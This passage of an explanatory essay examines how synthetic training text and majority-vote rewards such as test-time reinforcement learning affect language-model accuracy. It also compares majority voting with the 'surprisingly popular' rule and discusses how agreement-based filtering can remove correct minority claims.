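A stronger model is not necessarily a better checker. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarise news articles and trained new models on selected summaries. Choosing the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones worked best. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its choices worked about as well as random selection. Llama-2's choices worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. The new articles also gave Llama-2 information that it hadn't been trained on. A model choosing among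 its own answers to the eigenvalue problems had no such benefit.

Many factual questions have no easy equivalent of a proof checker or a unit test. A developer who uses a second language model to check claims about diets or history is mostly consulting a source trained on much the same text.

### Mixing synthetic and natural text

Synthetic text can also be useful in pretraining even if nobody checks its accuracy. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. The synthetic text included web pages that a model had rephrased and textbook-style chapters that a model had written from an outline.

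| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| One-third rephrased pages, two-thirds web pages | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, for large amounts of data |
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| Textbook-style text only | Notably higher loss |

The best share of rephrased text was usually about 30%. Text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better for training than text from an 8-billion-parameter one, and in one style it was worse.

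These results count against the strongest predictions of model collapse, at least for one round of training, which is all that Kang and colleagues tested. They provide little evidence about truth, because the tests measured how well a model predicted ordinary text, and a model can predict a popular myth very well.

Rephrasing also creates the kind of copy that MinHash misses. Claim frequencies stay about the same if developers rephrase a random sample of pages, but if they rephrase only pages that look well written, every claim on those pages counts at least twice, including the false ones. The claims in textbook-style chapters come from the model that wrote them, so these chapters can add that model's mistakes to the corpus. Kang and colleagues warn that large-scale use of generated text could embed misinformation in models.

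### Majority agreement as a reward

When no check is available, developers can use agreement among a model's own answers instead. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The reward normally comes from comparing the answer with a known solution. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which samples 64 answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to answers that match it and 0 to the rest.

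Without being given any correct solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while other models gained 1 to 5 points.

A model trained on its own majority answers can become more accurate than the majority vote it started with. On one set of problems, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was over 20 points higher than the accuracy of its original majority vote. The training labels come from a new vote at each step, so they improve as the model does.

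Zuo and colleagues also explain why training works when many of the labels are wrong. On the AIME problems, the majority answer was initially right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were the same as they would have been with the correct answer as the label. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong label either, and correctly received a reward of 0.

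The method is less safe than the 92% suggests. When a problem's label is wrong, only wrong answers earn a reward, so training on that problem still pushes the model towards its most common mistake. The improvement probably comes from problems with correct labels and from skills that carry over between problems.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a two-answer question 40% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer. If training always rewards the model's more common answer, the right answer's share falls to 25% after one round, 14% after two and 8% after three. This is conformist copying, with the model copying itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback and reports that the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

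Taking more samples prevents only some wrong labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two causes of wrong labels in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, the model usually gives the right answer but an unlucky sample has a wrong majority, which happens less often with more samples. In the second, the model's most probable answer is wrong, so more samples make a wrong label more certain, as the jury theorem implies. Nobody can tell from the votes alone whether a strong majority is right. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to reduce only the harm from unlucky samples. Their method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 comparisons.

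The method's success also depends on what the model could already do. When Zuo and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 points on the hardest. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that another model gained 21.3 points on MATH-500 but only 0.3 points on a set of logic puzzles, which brought its score there to 1.8%. Voting can make a model more consistent on problems it already tends to get right, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

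*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to answers that pass an outside check, which brings back individual learning. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives larger rewards for stronger agreement. This limits the damage from weak false majorities, but a popular misconception produces strong agreement and would earn a large reward.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

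A majority can be wrong even when some members of the group know the truth. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way to find out what those members know. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than they predicted.

For example, suppose that 65% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but that on average people expected 75% to say yes. "No" then has 35% support against an expected 25%, so it wins, and it is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. Most people who say yes know only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city, and they expect others to agree. Many people who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say yes, but they vote no themselves, which brings the actual yes vote below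 the prediction.

Prelec and colleagues explain the logic with two possible worlds. Suppose that, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, 60% of people would say yes if it were not and 90% would if it were. The majority says yes in both worlds, so the majority answer alone can't distinguish them. People know these figures but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If only 60% actually do, the vote is below the average prediction, which shows that "no" is right.

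Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with the same votes and confidence but different correct answers. One is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
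| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions separate the two cases, because they show how much of the vote comes from something everybody knows, such as Philadelphia's fame. An ordinary vote counts that shared evidence once for every voter. The method therefore partly corrects for sources with a common origin, and unlike deduplication, it doesn't require tracing who copied whom.

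In tests with people on 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. The rule also helped with art prices. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time, because the professionals all knew that expensive works are rare. The rule needed only about 25% of votes to choose the higher price.

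The method fails if nobody has the relevant evidence or if the evidence itself is misleading. It also adds little if people have no idea what others think. The economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out in an MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences article that if everyone guesses that others are split 50–50, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's.

The surprisingly popular rule has so far worked less well for language models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 125 votes on each question from five models, along with predictions of the vote. Neither majority voting nor the surprisingly popular rule was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth, and they rarely included a minority that knew the answer and expected the others to get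 it wrong. On one small set of very hard questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time, but accuracy on those questions was only 5.7%, so almost any rule that reversed the usual answer would have done well.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule was about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting, but its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Liu attributes the lower accuracy to shared pretraining data.

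*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if models' errors are independent and no model does worse than guessing, majority voting gives the correct answer a larger average lead than the surprisingly popular rule does. But the paper's version of the rule calculates models' predictions from how often they agree on other questions instead of asking for them, so it can't detect that a particular question, like the one about Philadelphia, is misleading.

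Ai and colleagues had more success with weights based on each model's accuracy, which they estimated from patterns of agreement without using the correct answers. On questions where at least two of four models chose the same wrong option, majority voting was 17.2% accurate, and the weights raised this to only 24.8%.

Ordinary text contains some predictions of the kind Prelec and colleagues collected. A writer who begins with "contrary to popular belief" gives an answer and also predicts that most people would disagree. A model could in principle learn to give such statements extra weight, but conspiracy theorists use the phrase too, and none of these experiments tested the idea on a training corpus.

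### Losing correct minority claims

Any filter that rewards agreement also removes correct claims that only a minority makes. Suppose that 80% of statements are right on 90% of questions, and only 30% are right on the other 10%, so 75% are right overall. If developers delete every statement that disagrees with the majority, 91% of the remaining statements are right, but the corpus no longer contains the right answer to 10% of the questions.

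Deleting minority statements gains less than it seems to. A model that matched the unfiltered corpus would already be right on 90% of questions near T = 0, because it would give the majority answer every time. If developers leave the minority's statements in, someone who later learns that the majority was wrong can still use them. Deletion is especially likely to remove new discoveries, because they start out as minority claims.

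Majority rewards can have the same effect inside a model. If the right answer has a probability of 5%, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 samples will contain it, and a checker can find it. If training on majority labels lowers that probability to 0.1%, the chance falls to 6%. Checking therefore needs to come before any training that rewards agreement. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its title from this kind of loss, and criticises earlier fixes for ignoring how labels get worse during training.

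Some methods aim to recover a correct minority answer. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) compares the model's reasoning and confidence as well as its final answers, and derives a threshold above which a well-supported minority can beat a larger wrong group. This should help when the wrong answers come from unrelated mistakes, but it may help less with a common misconception, because people who believe one often give the same reasons for it.

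Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model to read several proposed solutions and write a final one, rewarding it based on known correct answers. They deliberately included hard problems where only a minority of the solutions was right. The model outperformed majority voting on several tests, and it also worked on solutions from stronger models than those that produced its training solutions. Because it learned when to reject the majority answer from problems with checkable answers, how well that skill carries over to questions nobody can check remains to be tested.
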